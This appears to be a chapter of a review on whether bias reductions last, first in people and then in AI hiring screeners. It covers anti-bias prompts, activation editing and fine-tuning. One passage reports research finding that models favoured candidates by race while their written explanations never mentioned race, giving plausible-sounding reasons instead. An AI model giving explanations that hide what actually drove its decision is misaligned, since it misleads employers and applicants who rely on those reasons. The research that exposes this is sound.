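Lai, Marini and colleagues (2014) had earlier held a contest to find quick ways to lower the score. Teams of researchers submitted 17 short exercises, and the organisers tested them on 17,021 people. Eight lowered the score. The successful ones tended to link Black people with good things and White people with bad ones, or to give people a strategy for overriding their reactions. Asking people to take someone else's point of view or to think about equality did not help.

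In the 2016 paper, researchers retested those eight exercises. The most effective was a story in which a White man attacks the reader on the walk home from a bar and throws them into the boot of his car, and a young Black man rescues them. In another, participants played a simulated dodgeball game with Black teammates against White opponents who cheated. The researchers also added a ninth exercise, a sham that taught people to fake the test by slowing down whenever Black faces shared a key with bad words.

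Across two experiments with 6,321 students, none of them Black, all nine exercises lowered scores immediately. When the students retook the test, about three days later in one experiment and two in the other, no exercise had a detectable effect. Scores had risen back as much among students who returned sooner as among those who returned later, so the effects probably faded within about a day.

The share retained puts a figure on this. Scores tend to drift down with practice, so the fair comparison is with the untreated students at the same moment. In the larger experiment, untreated students scored 0.48 both times, while those who read the story scored 0.27 at first and 0.43 later:

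share retained = (0.48 − 0.43) / (0.48 − 0.27) = 0.05 / 0.21 = 24%

Averaged over all nine exercises and both experiments, the reduction in bias shrank from 0.42 standard deviations to 0.05, so only about 13% of it remained. A remainder that small could be due to chance.

Some of the reductions that faded may never have been real changes in bias. The sham exercise, which taught students to fake the test, produced by far the largest immediate reduction, 1.03 standard deviations, and almost none of it was left a few days later. No one thinks learning to fake a test changes a person's associations. Several of the genuine exercises also ended with an instruction to think "Black = Good" or to keep the story in mind during the test, so some of their immediate effect may have come from students following that instruction.

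The exercises also did not change the students' stated racial preferences. The smaller experiment measured support for affirmative action, which the exercises did not change either.

### Training that treats bias as a habit

The best-known evidence of a longer effect comes from a 2012 study by the psychologist Patricia Devine and her colleagues, who regard prejudice as a habit that people can break with practice. They showed 53 students a 45-minute interactive slideshow about how automatic biases form and lead to discrimination. It taught five strategies, such as noticing a stereotyped reaction and replacing it, or seeking more contact with people from other groups. Another 38 students learned only their score on the association test. Everyone took the test before the training, and again four and eight weeks later.

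The trained students' average score fell from 0.47 to 0.32 at four weeks and 0.30 at eight. The other students went from 0.42 to 0.54 and then 0.47. Measured from each group's starting point, the training lowered scores, relative to no training, by

- four weeks: (0.47 − 0.32) + (0.54 − 0.42) = 0.27
- eight weeks: (0.47 − 0.30) + (0.47 − 0.42) = 0.22

About four fifths of the four-week effect remained at eight weeks. But nobody took the test straight after the slideshow, so these figures don't include any fading in the first month. Nearly half of the four-week effect came from a rise in the untrained students' scores, which could easily be luck in a group of 38.

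Members of the same team (Forscher, Mitamura and colleagues, 2017) then repeated the experiment with 292 students, who took the test every other day for two weeks. This time, scores fell at the same rate in the trained and untrained groups. The researchers acknowledged that the original result could have been a false positive, but also thought that so much practice at the test might have hidden a real effect. As in 2012, the training did make students more concerned about discrimination than untrained students were.

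Two years later, the team invited the same students to comment on an essay, supposedly for the student newspaper, which argued that racial stereotypes are useful. Among those who had taken the training, 79% posted a comment disagreeing with the essay, compared with 48% of the others. The two groups did not differ detectably in how strongly they disagreed in private or how much they gave to a charity that fights racial discrimination. Only 77 people finished this part. Fewer trained students than untrained students agreed to take part (42 versus 66), and those who did may have been more interested in speaking up.

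*Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work* (Cox, 2022) describes a larger trial whose results conflict with those of the failed replication. Among its 957 participants, the trained group's scores fell and were still lower six weeks later, while the untrained group's scores did not change. Two to three years later, 320 of the participants took part in an apparently unrelated study, and the trained ones relied less on stereotypes.

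If that holds up, it is the best evidence that a single training session can change these scores for more than a few days. But Cox helped to develop the training and delivers it to companies and public bodies, so he has a stake in the results. Some of his figures are also hard to reconcile. He writes that trained participants in a mock class discussion raised bias and inclusion 181% more than the others overall, but only 20.7% and 12.5% more when discussing the two relevant articles.

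### Whether a better score means fairer behaviour

*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) pooled 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The procedures could change people's scores on association tests, though often only slightly, and their effects on behaviour were generally trivial. There was no evidence that changing people's scores changed their behaviour.

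The quick relapse in the test scores is weak evidence about hiring. A recruiter might return to their old score within a day but keep a new habit of checking each applicant's qualifications, or keep a better score but treat applicants as before.

### Courses at work

In 2019 the behavioural scientist Edward Chang and colleagues published a trial of a short online course on bias with 3,016 employees of a global organisation. They tracked the employees' attitudes and some of their real decisions at work for up to 20 weeks. The course improved attitudes but not behaviour among groups of employees who initially supported women less. It changed behaviour somewhat only in groups that already strongly supported women.

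Calvin Lai and Jaclyn Lisnek found more of an initial effect in a 2023 study of 3,764 American police officers. Right after a day-long course, the officers knew more about bias, were more worried about it and intended to use the techniques they had learned. A month later they still knew more, but their concern had faded, and they had used the techniques less than they had planned.

*Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring* (Arslan, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites both courses as examples of training with largely no effect on behaviour, but they failed differently. The officers' concern rose and then fell, so a refresher might help. The employees whose behaviour most needed to change never changed it, so a refresher would have nothing to restore. Reports that "training doesn't last" often fail to distinguish these problems, which call for different remedies.

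### A workshop for university departments

The most encouraging result over several years comes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Devine, Forscher and colleagues (2017), in *A gender bias habit-breaking intervention led to increased hiring of female faculty*, studied almost all of its departments in science, engineering, mathematics and medicine. They combined six small departments into two groups, which left 92 units, and paired these by size and field. They randomly chose one unit in each pair to get a two-and-a-half-hour workshop on gender bias, then compared hiring in the two years before the workshops began with the two years after they ended.

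In the departments that had the workshop, women were 32% of the 85 people hired beforehand and 47% of the 101 hired afterwards. In the other departments, the share barely changed, from 33% of 109 hires to 32% of 113. The paper describes an 18-point rise in the workshop departments, but its table shows a rise of 15 points. The 18-point figure matches the difference afterwards between the workshop departments, at 47%, and the statistical model's estimate for the others, at 29%.

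The effect is large by either figure, but the evidence for it is only suggestive. If the workshop had no effect, chance would produce a difference in trends at least this big about 7 times in 100. The team could not strengthen the evidence by recruiting more participants, because the university had no more departments.

If the effect is real, it lasted well. The workshops were spread over two years, so some of the hires probably came more than three years after their department's workshop. But the team reported the two later years as a single figure, so we can't tell whether the effect was fading. The overall share of women on the faculty barely changed, rising from 22% to 24% in the workshop departments and from 21% to 23% in the others.

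A change may last longer in a department than in one person, because colleagues can remind one another of it and pass it on to newcomers. Cox mentions a study in which the training had a stronger effect on non-attendees who worked closely with an attendee than on the attendees themselves.

These figures show that women got more of the jobs, but not that the departments treated men and women equally. Devine and colleagues argue that hiring should be balanced if equal numbers of qualified men and women applied, but they give no figures for applicants. If women made up half of the qualified applicants, the workshop may have removed a bias against them. If women made up 30%, departments hiring 47% women may have started to favour them or become better at persuading them to accept offers.

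### A video just before the decision

Companies often give diversity training when people join, or once a year, which may be months before they next hire anyone. Arslan and colleagues tested training that arrived just before a hiring decision, at a telecommunications and engineering company with about 100,000 employees. When a job's applications were ready to review, managers in the training group got an e-mail with a link to a seven-minute video, in which two senior executives asked them to look at a broad range of skills, think about what was missing from their team and try to hire someone with an underrepresented background or perspective. A second group got a similar video about building effective teams, which did not mention diversity, and a third got nothing.

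The main analysis covers 10,433 vacancies in the second half of 2022. Compared with no video, the diversity video made managers 3.0 percentage points more likely to shortlist at least one woman, but it had no statistically significant effect on the hiring of women. For applicants from outside the country where the job was based, it raised the chance of shortlisting by 2.7 points and of hiring by 2.1. The video about effective teams had no clear effect on any of these outcomes.

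These averages include every manager in the training group, whether or not they watched the optional video. The paper estimates that the effect on the shortlisting of women was 19.5 points for managers whom the company's system recorded as playing the video. Dividing 3.0 by 19.5 implies that the system recorded a viewing for only about 15% of vacancies, although the researchers suspect that it missed some. A mandatory video might therefore do more, but it might also provoke the resentment that the company hoped to avoid by making viewing voluntary.

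The trial also offers a test of whether the effect lasted. Managers who did not click on the link got one reminder, but nobody got a new invitation when they filled another job. Later vacancies therefore show what remained of a single message. The supplement to the paper gives enough detail to work out the two effects separately:

| Outcome | Effect on the first vacancy, in points | Effect on later vacancies, in points |
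|---|---|---|
| At least one woman shortlisted | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| Woman hired | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| At least one foreign applicant shortlisted | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Foreign applicant hired | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The share retained is 91% for the hiring of foreign applicants and 243% for the shortlisting of women, but neither figure is very reliable. The later estimates have standard errors of about 2 points, and none of the differences between first and later vacancies is statistically significant. The later column also includes only managers who hired more than once, who may differ from the rest. However, the effect on the shortlisting of women in later vacancies is significant on its own, so it does not seem to have vanished after one decision. The trial lasted about six months, so it can't show what happened after that.

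Arslan and colleagues had expected the effect to fade, and they offer two reasons why it may not have. Managers who interviewed a wider range of people may have come to think better of them. Or the video may have taught managers that senior executives cared about diversity and might hold them accountable. In the second case, the effect could end when the executives leave or change their minds, even if managers still remember the video.

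The video asked for a more diverse workforce, so its success does not show that it reduced discrimination. Women were 22% of all applicants, and they averaged 25% of the shortlist for filled vacancies in the group that got no video. This suggests no obvious shortfall of women to correct, but the women who applied may have been better qualified than the men. An average over vacancies is also not strictly comparable with a share of all applicants. Foreign applicants were 35% of the total but only about 20% of the average shortlist, which could reflect discrimination, work permits or language requirements.

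### Auditing people after an intervention

A correspondence audit could settle the question of equal treatment, because it compares applicants with equal qualifications. Researchers would randomly choose which recruiters get the training, send applications to all of them, and compare the callback gaps:

effect of training = gap among untrained recruiters − gap among trained recruiters

The difficulty is size. Each gap is already a difference between two callback rates, so the result depends on four rates, each with its own sampling error. If *p* is the typical callback rate and *n* the number of applications in each of the four groups, the standard error is roughly

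√(4p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose the callback rate is 8% and the gap is 3.2 points in favour of White-sounding names, as in the 2004 résumé experiment, and the training halves the gap. Researchers would need about 9,000 applications in each group, or 36,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. The 2004 experiment used 4,870. Researchers would then have to repeat the audit months later to calculate what share of the reduction remained.

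A few researchers have run smaller trials of this kind outside hiring. In 2017 the political scientists Daniel Butler and Charles Crabtree published one on American elected officials. They told some of the officials about research showing racial bias in how politicians respond to the public, then audited the officials with messages from people with Black- and White-sounding names. Learning about the research did not detectably reduce their bias.

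Albert Fang, Andrew Guess and Macartan Humphreys studied nearly 700 landlords in New York City in a trial published in 2019. The city government reminded some of them about the law against discrimination and the penalties for breaking it. The audit found that Hispanic applicants were about 6 percentage points less likely than White ones to get a callback or an offer. It also found some evidence that the message reduced discrimination against Hispanic applicants, but none that it reduced discrimination against Black applicants.

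An audit is a much harder test than a questionnaire, because the officials and landlords had no reason to suspect that any particular message was part of an experiment. Neither trial provides a figure for the share of the initial improvement that lasted, because the officials showed no initial improvement and it is uncertain whether the landlords did.

### Basketball referees after bad publicity

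The clearest case of people losing a bias and not regaining it comes from professional basketball. In May 2007 American newspapers reported a study by the economists Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers, who had found that referees in the National Basketball Association called relatively more fouls on players of a different race from their own. In a 2018 paper, Price, Wolfers and Devin Pope found that the bias had continued in the seasons between the end of the original data and the news coverage, so it was not already fading. After the coverage it disappeared, and it had not returned by the end of their data three seasons later.

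The share retained was close to 1 over three years, in real decisions by experienced professionals. The economists concluded that the referees had probably changed how they made calls once they knew about the bias. But the publicity was not randomly assigned, and a betting scandal involving a referee brought additional scrutiny that same summer.

Referees' decisions are also easier to check than recruiters', which should help a correction to last. Referees make their calls in front of cameras, and anyone can count the fouls afterwards, whereas a recruiter who ignores an application leaves outsiders much less to examine.

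## Whether fixes to language models hold outside the test that showed them working

Unlike the students' better test scores, a fix to a frozen language model does not wear off within days. But it may fail when an employer's prompt includes details that the researchers' test left out, such as a limit on how many people the employer can interview.

### A sentence against discrimination

In 2023 Alex Tamkin and colleagues tested a language model's decisions about things like whether to hire someone or give them credit. They used 116 scenarios written by a language model, each about a paragraph long, and varied the race and gender of the person described. The gaps between groups nearly closed when they told the model that it was really important for race, gender, age and similar traits not to influence the decision.

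Karvonen and Marks (2025) describe the experiment this way in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, and they used it as the starting point for a harder test. If the result held up, any employer could fix a model by adding one sentence to the prompt, without access to its weights.

### The same prompts with a real company's details

Karvonen and Marks took more than 100 real résumés from IT workers and made four versions of each, with names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman. They told the models to act as a screening agent and say whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions:

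- a reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a warning, taken from Tamkin's team, not to discriminate either against historically disadvantaged groups or in their favour
- a request to check for hidden assumptions
- several paragraphs on what fair hiring means

In the simple version of the test, the prompt contained little beyond the résumé and the instruction. The realistic version also named Meta as the employer, listed the cities where it was hiring and included text about the company's culture from its public careers page.

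The table shows seven of the eight models in the study. Each figure is an average over the four anti-bias prompts, and the callback rate is the share of candidates the model recommended for interview. All the gaps favour Black candidates except Gemma-3 12B's in the simple test, which favours White candidates.

| Model | Race gap in the simple test, in points | Race gap with Meta's details, in points | Callback rate in the simple test | Callback rate with Meta's details |
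|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.7 | 10.3 | 86% | 53% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | 84% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 75% | 59% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 95% | 80% |

Gender gaps also grew, though usually by less, and on average favoured women in all seven models. GPT-4o already favoured women by 3.8 points in the simple test, even with the anti-bias prompts.

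High callback rates in the simple test may be part of the reason. Every model accepted at least three quarters of the candidates, so few were close enough to rejection for a name to matter. Meta's details made all the models more selective, and the two that still accepted 80% or more had the smallest gaps.

Another of the experiments fits this explanation. Three commercial models accepted roughly 70% to 90% of candidates for the Meta jobs when they had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. Karvonen and Marks describe the racial bias as gone under this condition, although GPT-4o's acceptance rates for Black and White candidates still differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. When they then told the models to accept only candidates in about the top 10%, gaps of 4.6 to 7.8 points appeared. With one of the anti-bias prompts, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of Black candidates,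 twice the rate for White candidates.

The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases on Meta's page about welcoming people from all backgrounds. Those phrases might have encouraged the models to favour minority candidates. The warning against favouring disadvantaged groups did not prevent the gaps either. With that warning in the prompt, Gemini favoured Black candidates by 10.8 points.

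The published results do not show how the same models performed in the realistic test without an anti-bias prompt, so nobody can calculate how much of the original improvement carried over. The prompts may have narrowed the gap, had no effect on it, or helped cause it by drawing attention to race. The experiment does show that a model can pass a simple audit with an anti-bias prompt and still treat equal candidates unequally once an employer adds ordinary details to the same prompt.

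The tests covered only IT jobs and did not include detailed job descriptions. Developers have also released several generations of models since mid-2025, so the gaps may be a different size in the models employers use now.

### Explanations that never mention race

An employer may not be able to catch such bias by reading the model's reasons. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case where a model mentioned the candidate's race or gender as a factor. They then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its built-in step-by-step reasoning, changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. None of the model's explanations acknowledged that race or gender had affected the decision.

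One of these résumés described about 20 years of IT work in the military. Claude recommended an interview when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, because the candidate's skills would transfer to a private company. It recommended rejection when the name was Todd Baker, partly because the candidate had worked mainly in government and the military. Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself, so a recruiter who reviews the model's decisions one at a time is unlikely to catch this kind of bias.

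### How activation editing works

Karvonen and Marks also tried a fix inside the model, called activation editing. A language model passes each token of a text through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the token as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers, as gender did in the word embeddings that Bolukbasi's team repaired. Activation editing changes where the activation lies along such a direction without changing the model's weights.

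The method has four steps, repeated for race and for gender at every layer:

1. Run the model on texts about two groups, such as White and Black people, and average the activations for each group. Karvonen and Marks used Tamkin's scenarios for this, not the résumés they would later test.
2. Subtract one average from the other. The difference is the direction that separates the groups. Rescale it so that a few unusually large numbers do not dominate, and set its length to 1.
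3. Find each group's average position along that direction, and take the midpoint.
4. Whenever the model processes a new text, move every activation to the midpoint along that direction.

If *v* is an activation, *u* the direction and *b* the midpoint, the edited activation is

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose the average position along this direction is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, so the midpoint is 2. The edit subtracts 0.8 from an activation at 2.8 and adds 0.9 to one at 1.1, which moves both to 2. The two activations no longer differ along this direction, and everything at right angles to it stays the same.

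The repair to word embeddings moved each neutral word to zero instead of to a midpoint. Zero lies below both groups' averages in this example, so moving everything there would give the model activations unlike its usual ones. When Karvonen and Marks tried zero in early tests, the Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers.

### How well the editing carried over

Editing requires access to a model's internal numbers, so Karvonen and Marks could test it only on the four open models, whose weights anyone can download. They report that editing usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. This held with Meta's details, and also with General Motors as the employer and an instruction to accept only the top candidates.

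Those figures are averages over the four anti-bias prompts, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out. After editing, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points with one prompt and men by 3.2 with another, yet its average gender gap was 0.7 points. An employer using a single prompt could therefore see a larger gap than the average suggests. Some of the differences between prompts are probably due to chance, since each prompt's gap is based on only about 220 matched pairs.

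A fairer summary averages the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their direction. By that measure, calculated from the published results for the Meta test, editing cut the average racial gap from 7.0 points to 1.1 and the average gender gap from 3.0 to 1.6. The fix therefore worked very well for race and moderately well for gender in a setting that its designers had not used to build it.

In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and signalled race with a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students have been White. That line alone produced average gaps of 2 to 8 points in favour of candidates from the historically Black colleges.

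Colleges differ in prestige and location as well as race, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race. But editing along the race direction, which came from entirely different texts, shrank the average gap to about 2 points or less in every model. The fix therefore worked on a cue it did not target, which is close to the test that could settle whether debiasing removes a bias or only hides it. The edit overshot in one case, when Gemma-3 12B, given one of the prompts, went from favouring the historically Black colleges by 8.6 points to favouring the others by 4.5. The experiment did not test dialect, where researchers have found some of the most persistent hidden associations.

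### What the editing cost

To check for damage to the models' general ability, Karvonen and Marks gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Mistral's score fell by 0.1 points and Gemma-2's by 0.5. The larger Gemma-3 model lost 1.1 points and the smaller one 3.7.

Editing also changed how many candidates the models accepted. In the simple test, the callback rate moved by less than 2 points, but with Meta's details it rose from 53% to 67% in Gemma-3 12B and fell from 40% to 33% in Mistral. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to correcting bias, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Before editing, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates. Closing that gap should have produced a rate between the two, but both groups ended up at 67%. In Mistral, the rate for Black candidates fell from 46% to 33%, while the rate for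 White candidates barely changed.

Equal treatment is still an improvement, and an employer can adjust how strict a model is. But the editing evidently affected more than race and gender. MMLU cannot show whether the edited models chose better or worse candidates, and the study did not measure how well any candidate would have done the job.

Developers could edit their own commercial models, but customers who use them over the internet can't. With an open model, the fix works only while the editing code is running, so anyone who runs the original weights without that code gets the original bias.

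### Two smaller models

Two months earlier, Nguyen and Tan had reached less hopeful conclusions about both kinds of fix in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025). They studied two small open models, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B. The models decided whether to admit students to university or hire people for jobs, given each applicant's name and three qualifications. For a job applicant, these were years of experience, a degree and the number of referrals from employees.

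The study measured bias by presenting the same qualifications to the model under Asian, Black, Latino and White names. The bias score is the standard deviation of the model's four answers for each applicant, averaged over all applicants. It is 0 if the model always gives all four names the same answer, and 50 if it always accepts two and rejects the other two.

Anti-bias prompts often made matters worse. A prompt telling Gemma not to discriminate by race, gender or religion raised its bias score in hiring from 8.6 to 20.3. Four of the other five prompts made it reject every job applicant. LLaMA instead accepted almost every applicant with any of the six prompts. Nguyen and Tan reported acceptance rates alongside the bias score because a model that rejects everyone gets a perfect score of 0.

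They edited 500 directions in Gemma's activations rather than one, looking for directions that together represented the applicant's race. To find them, they copied the part of the activation along candidate directions from one applicant to another, and adjusted the directions until the model's decision changed as if the name had changed. In about 85% of test cases, copying this part then had the same effect as changing the name. To remove the bias, they replaced this part of each applicant's activation with the average over applicants of all races.

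The edit cut Gemma's bias score by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring, and changed the acceptance rate only slightly. LLaMA's score fell by a third in admissions but rose in hiring, where the edit reversed the gap between applicants with Asian names and those with White names. LLaMA accepted 83% of applicants with Asian names and 50% of those with White names before the edit, and 20% and 85% afterwards.

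Nguyen and Tan then checked whether an edit learned on one task worked on another. In Gemma, the edit learned on admissions cut the bias score in hiring from 7.3 to 2.7. But when they presented the admissions profiles as a bulleted list instead of sentences, the same edit cut the model's acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race, the edit did no better than a crude control that averaged everything in the layer. None of the transfers they tried with LLaMA worked.

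The two prompts differed in more than layout, although the paper describes the switch to a list as seemingly innocuous. The version in sentences told Gemma to be very selective because the university accepted only 1% of applicants, while the list version gave an acceptance rate of 20%. So the failure may not be due to the layout alone.

### Why the two studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured bias. Karvonen and Marks reported the net gap, while Nguyen and Tan's score counts every change, whichever group benefits. Nguyen and Tan's results look more like Karvonen and Marks's when expressed as a net gap. In hiring, Gemma favoured White over Black applicants by 7.5 points before editing and Black over White applicants by 1.5 points afterwards. The bias score fell by only 38% because names still changed some decisions, though no longer mostly in the same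 direction.

Another difference is that Nguyen and Tan looked for prompts that produced bias so they could examine it, while Karvonen and Marks started from a test that earlier researchers had used to show that anti-bias prompts work. The high failure rate of anti-bias prompts in Nguyen and Tan's study is therefore weak evidence of how often they fail in general.

Model size probably matters too. The open models in the later study had 12 to 27 billion weights, up to about ten times as many as the earlier ones. A small model may respond to a sentence about discrimination by becoming stricter or more lenient with every applicant, without connecting the sentence to the names. The earlier models were also given only three facts about each applicant, and a name may affect the decision more in that case than in a full résumé.

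Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and every token, along one direction for race and one for gender, which they had learned from a wide variety of scenarios. Nguyen and Tan edited 500 directions at one layer, for the last token only, and learned them from a single type of prompt. Directions learned from one type of prompt may reflect features of that prompt as well as race, which could explain why Nguyen and Tan's edit stopped working when the prompt changed. But neither team tried the other's method on its own models, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results is due to the method and how much to the models.

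Both studies imply that employers need to audit a model with their own prompt, their own job requirements and a realistic limit on the number of interviews, and should repeat the audit whenever any of these changes. A developer therefore can't certify a model as fair for every customer.

### A debiased screening tool in use

Evidence from real hiring is rare because companies seldom share it. The largest study so far concerns pymetrics, which screens job applicants with online games designed to measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) argued, much as Mullainathan did, that, unlike biased people, "at least the AI can be corrected". It also said that it debiased all its algorithms.

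These algorithms were not language models. For each job, pymetrics had at least 50 of the client's current employees play the games, then trained a program to distinguish their results from those of other players. The program was not given the players' race or gender. Before releasing it, the company tested it on a separate group of players, usually more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each racial group. If the pass rates broke the four-fifths rule that American regulators use, the company retrained the program until it met the rule, or abandoned it.

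Academics at Northeastern University audited this process in 2020, as Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. The auditors read the source code and confirmed that it applied the rule correctly. They also tried to get a biased program past the test by feeding in rigged employee data, as a dishonest client might, and could not. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues wrote in a public summary, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, that the company had passed.

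The company paid for the audit, and some of its staff were co-authors of the academic paper, though the auditors took payment in advance and kept the right to publish bad results. More importantly, the audit covered only the test before release, not what happened when real people applied for jobs.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later analysed the company's records of about 4.2 million real applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company had no right to edit or veto the researchers' work.

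With applications pooled, the programs recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But American guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, and when the researchers did so, 10.6% of positions failed it for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. Just over a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions that failed the rule for Black applicants. If the programs had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as the most favoured group in the positions that failed the rule, they would have recommended about 41,000 more applications.

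Pooling can hide such disparities, much as the average across occupations in *Automating inequality?* did. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

The true number of failing positions may be higher, because only 40% of applicants stated their race and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 did. As with the hospital algorithm, race was not an input, so any disparity had to come through other information, in this case how people played the games. The disparities therefore do not mean that the programs treated people with the same game results differently by race.

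The company's own test examined each program separately, so pooling does not explain why it missed the problem. The most likely explanation is that the test used a balanced group from the company's database, which differed from the applicants for a particular finance job in a particular city. The racial groups among those applicants may have differed more in how they played. If a program had only just met the 80% threshold in the test, a small change could make it miss the threshold in use. Cut-off scores may also have differed, since clients could choose their own.

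Bommasani and colleagues could not see how the company had developed the programs, so they could not test these explanations. They also had no versions from before debiasing, and the disparities might have been much worse without it.

The company said it also checked its programs every year against real applicants' results, which is the right kind of check for this problem. But the auditors had agreed to leave those annual checks out of their review, and the later study does not report whether the checks flagged any of the failing positions or whether the company retrained the programs.

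## Whether bias returns when a language model is fine-tuned

When a customer fine-tunes a language model, the training changes the weights that hold the developer's fix for bias. The customer may not be thinking about bias. For example, a hospital chain might train a model on its past hiring decisions, and a farm supplier might train one on advice about livestock.

Fine-tuning can bring bias back in three ways. First, the new data may be biased, so the model relearns the bias that the developer had removed. If a hospital chain rarely hired men as nurses, for example, a model trained on its hiring records will learn to reject them. Second, the data may be harmless, but the training overwrites the developer's fix and the old bias returns. Third, the data may teach behaviour that is appropriate in one context, which the model then applies in another where it is not. A model that learns to select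 animals by sex for breeding might begin to select people by sex for jobs.

Better fine-tuning data would help keep a model from relearning bias, and a developer could reapply a fix that fine-tuning had overwritten. Neither remedy would necessarily stop behaviour learned in fine-tuning from spreading to other tasks.

### Telling relearning from overwriting

Auditing a debiased model before and after fine-tuning shows whether its bias has grown, but not why. To find out why, researchers can fine-tune two copies of the model, one debiased and one never debiased, on the same data. The gaps below are invented. They are in percentage points, and all favour White-sounding names.

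| | Before fine-tuning | After, if the model relearns bias | After, if training overwrites the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-debiased copy | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Debiased copy | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If the model relearns bias from the new data, the gap grows by 2 points in both the debiased and the never-debiased copy, so the debiased copy's gap is still 3 points smaller. If training overwrites the fix, the never-debiased copy's gap doesn't change, and the debiased copy's gap grows to match it.

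The never-debiased copy plays the same role as the untreated students in the experiments on people. With N for its gap and D for the gap of the debiased copy,

share retained = (N after − D after) / (N before − D before)

This gives (6 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1 for relearning and (4 − 4)/(4 − 1) = 0 for overwriting. In the relearning case, a researcher without the second copy would see the debiased model's gap rise from 1 to 3 and conclude that two thirds of the fix had been lost.

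The comparison can still mislead if the new data contain exactly the bias that the original model had. The never-debiased copy then has no further bias to learn and stays at 4, while the debiased copy relearns the bias and rises to 4. Overwriting would produce the same result. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by repeating the experiment with data that contain no information about the groups. If the debiased copy's bias still rises, training is overwriting the fix.

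### An older dispute

Between 2020 and 2022, three teams studied the problem in BERT, RoBERTa and similar models, which Google, Facebook and others had released a few years earlier. These models turn a text into numbers rather than hold conversations. Researchers add a classifier on top and fine-tune the whole system for a task such as detecting hate speech.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that the effects of debiasing could survive later fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset while reducing its bias, discarded the classifier, and fine-tuned the rest of the model on a second dataset without further debiasing. They also put a control copy through both rounds of training with no debiasing.

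The six datasets covered three problems. Hate speech detectors flagged harmless sentences for mentioning a group such as Muslims, toxicity detectors flagged African American English, and other systems relied on gender stereotypes about occupations. One fix penalised the model when certain words, such as the names of groups, influenced its answer. The other trained a second program to predict a trait such as dialect from the model's internal numbers, and adjusted the model until the predictions failed.

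The team tested the hate speech detectors on 25,000 harmless sentences from the *New York Times*, each of which mentioned a group. When the first round of training used posts from the social network Gab and the second used posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the detector debiased in the first round correctly labeled 81.2% of the sentences as not hateful, compared with 77.0% for the control. With the datasets in the opposite order, the figures were 75.3% and 66.7%, though these varied a lot between runs. Debiasing during the second round instead gave 83.7% when that round used Stormfront and 81.2% when it used Gab. Debiasing in the first round therefore still helped after the second, but less than debiasing in the second round did.

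The result for gender was less encouraging. The team debiased a model that predicted people's occupations, then retrained it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Its accuracy score was 9.3 points higher on sentences that fitted gender stereotypes than on sentences that contradicted them. The gap was 10.5 points for a control that had not been debiased, and 8.0 for a model that had never been trained on occupations. Training on occupations had therefore added bias, and debiasing removed only part of it.

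Jin and colleagues also tried to protect the fix by freezing the model's weights in the second round and training only the new classifier. This reduced bias in one of three tests and increased it in the other two. They suggested that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the new task and so relies on crude cues. Freezing the weights doesn't guarantee that a fix will keep working when the task changes.

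In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) found that debiasing a language model did not reliably reduce its gender bias after fine-tuning. They applied three debiasing methods to each of seven models. Before fine-tuning, all three methods reduced bias on tests of whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart. The researchers then fine-tuned the debiased and ordinary copies on the same data for three tasks. The debiased copies tended to show less gender bias than the ordinary ones when judging how similar two sentences are, but more when predicting occupations from biographies or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

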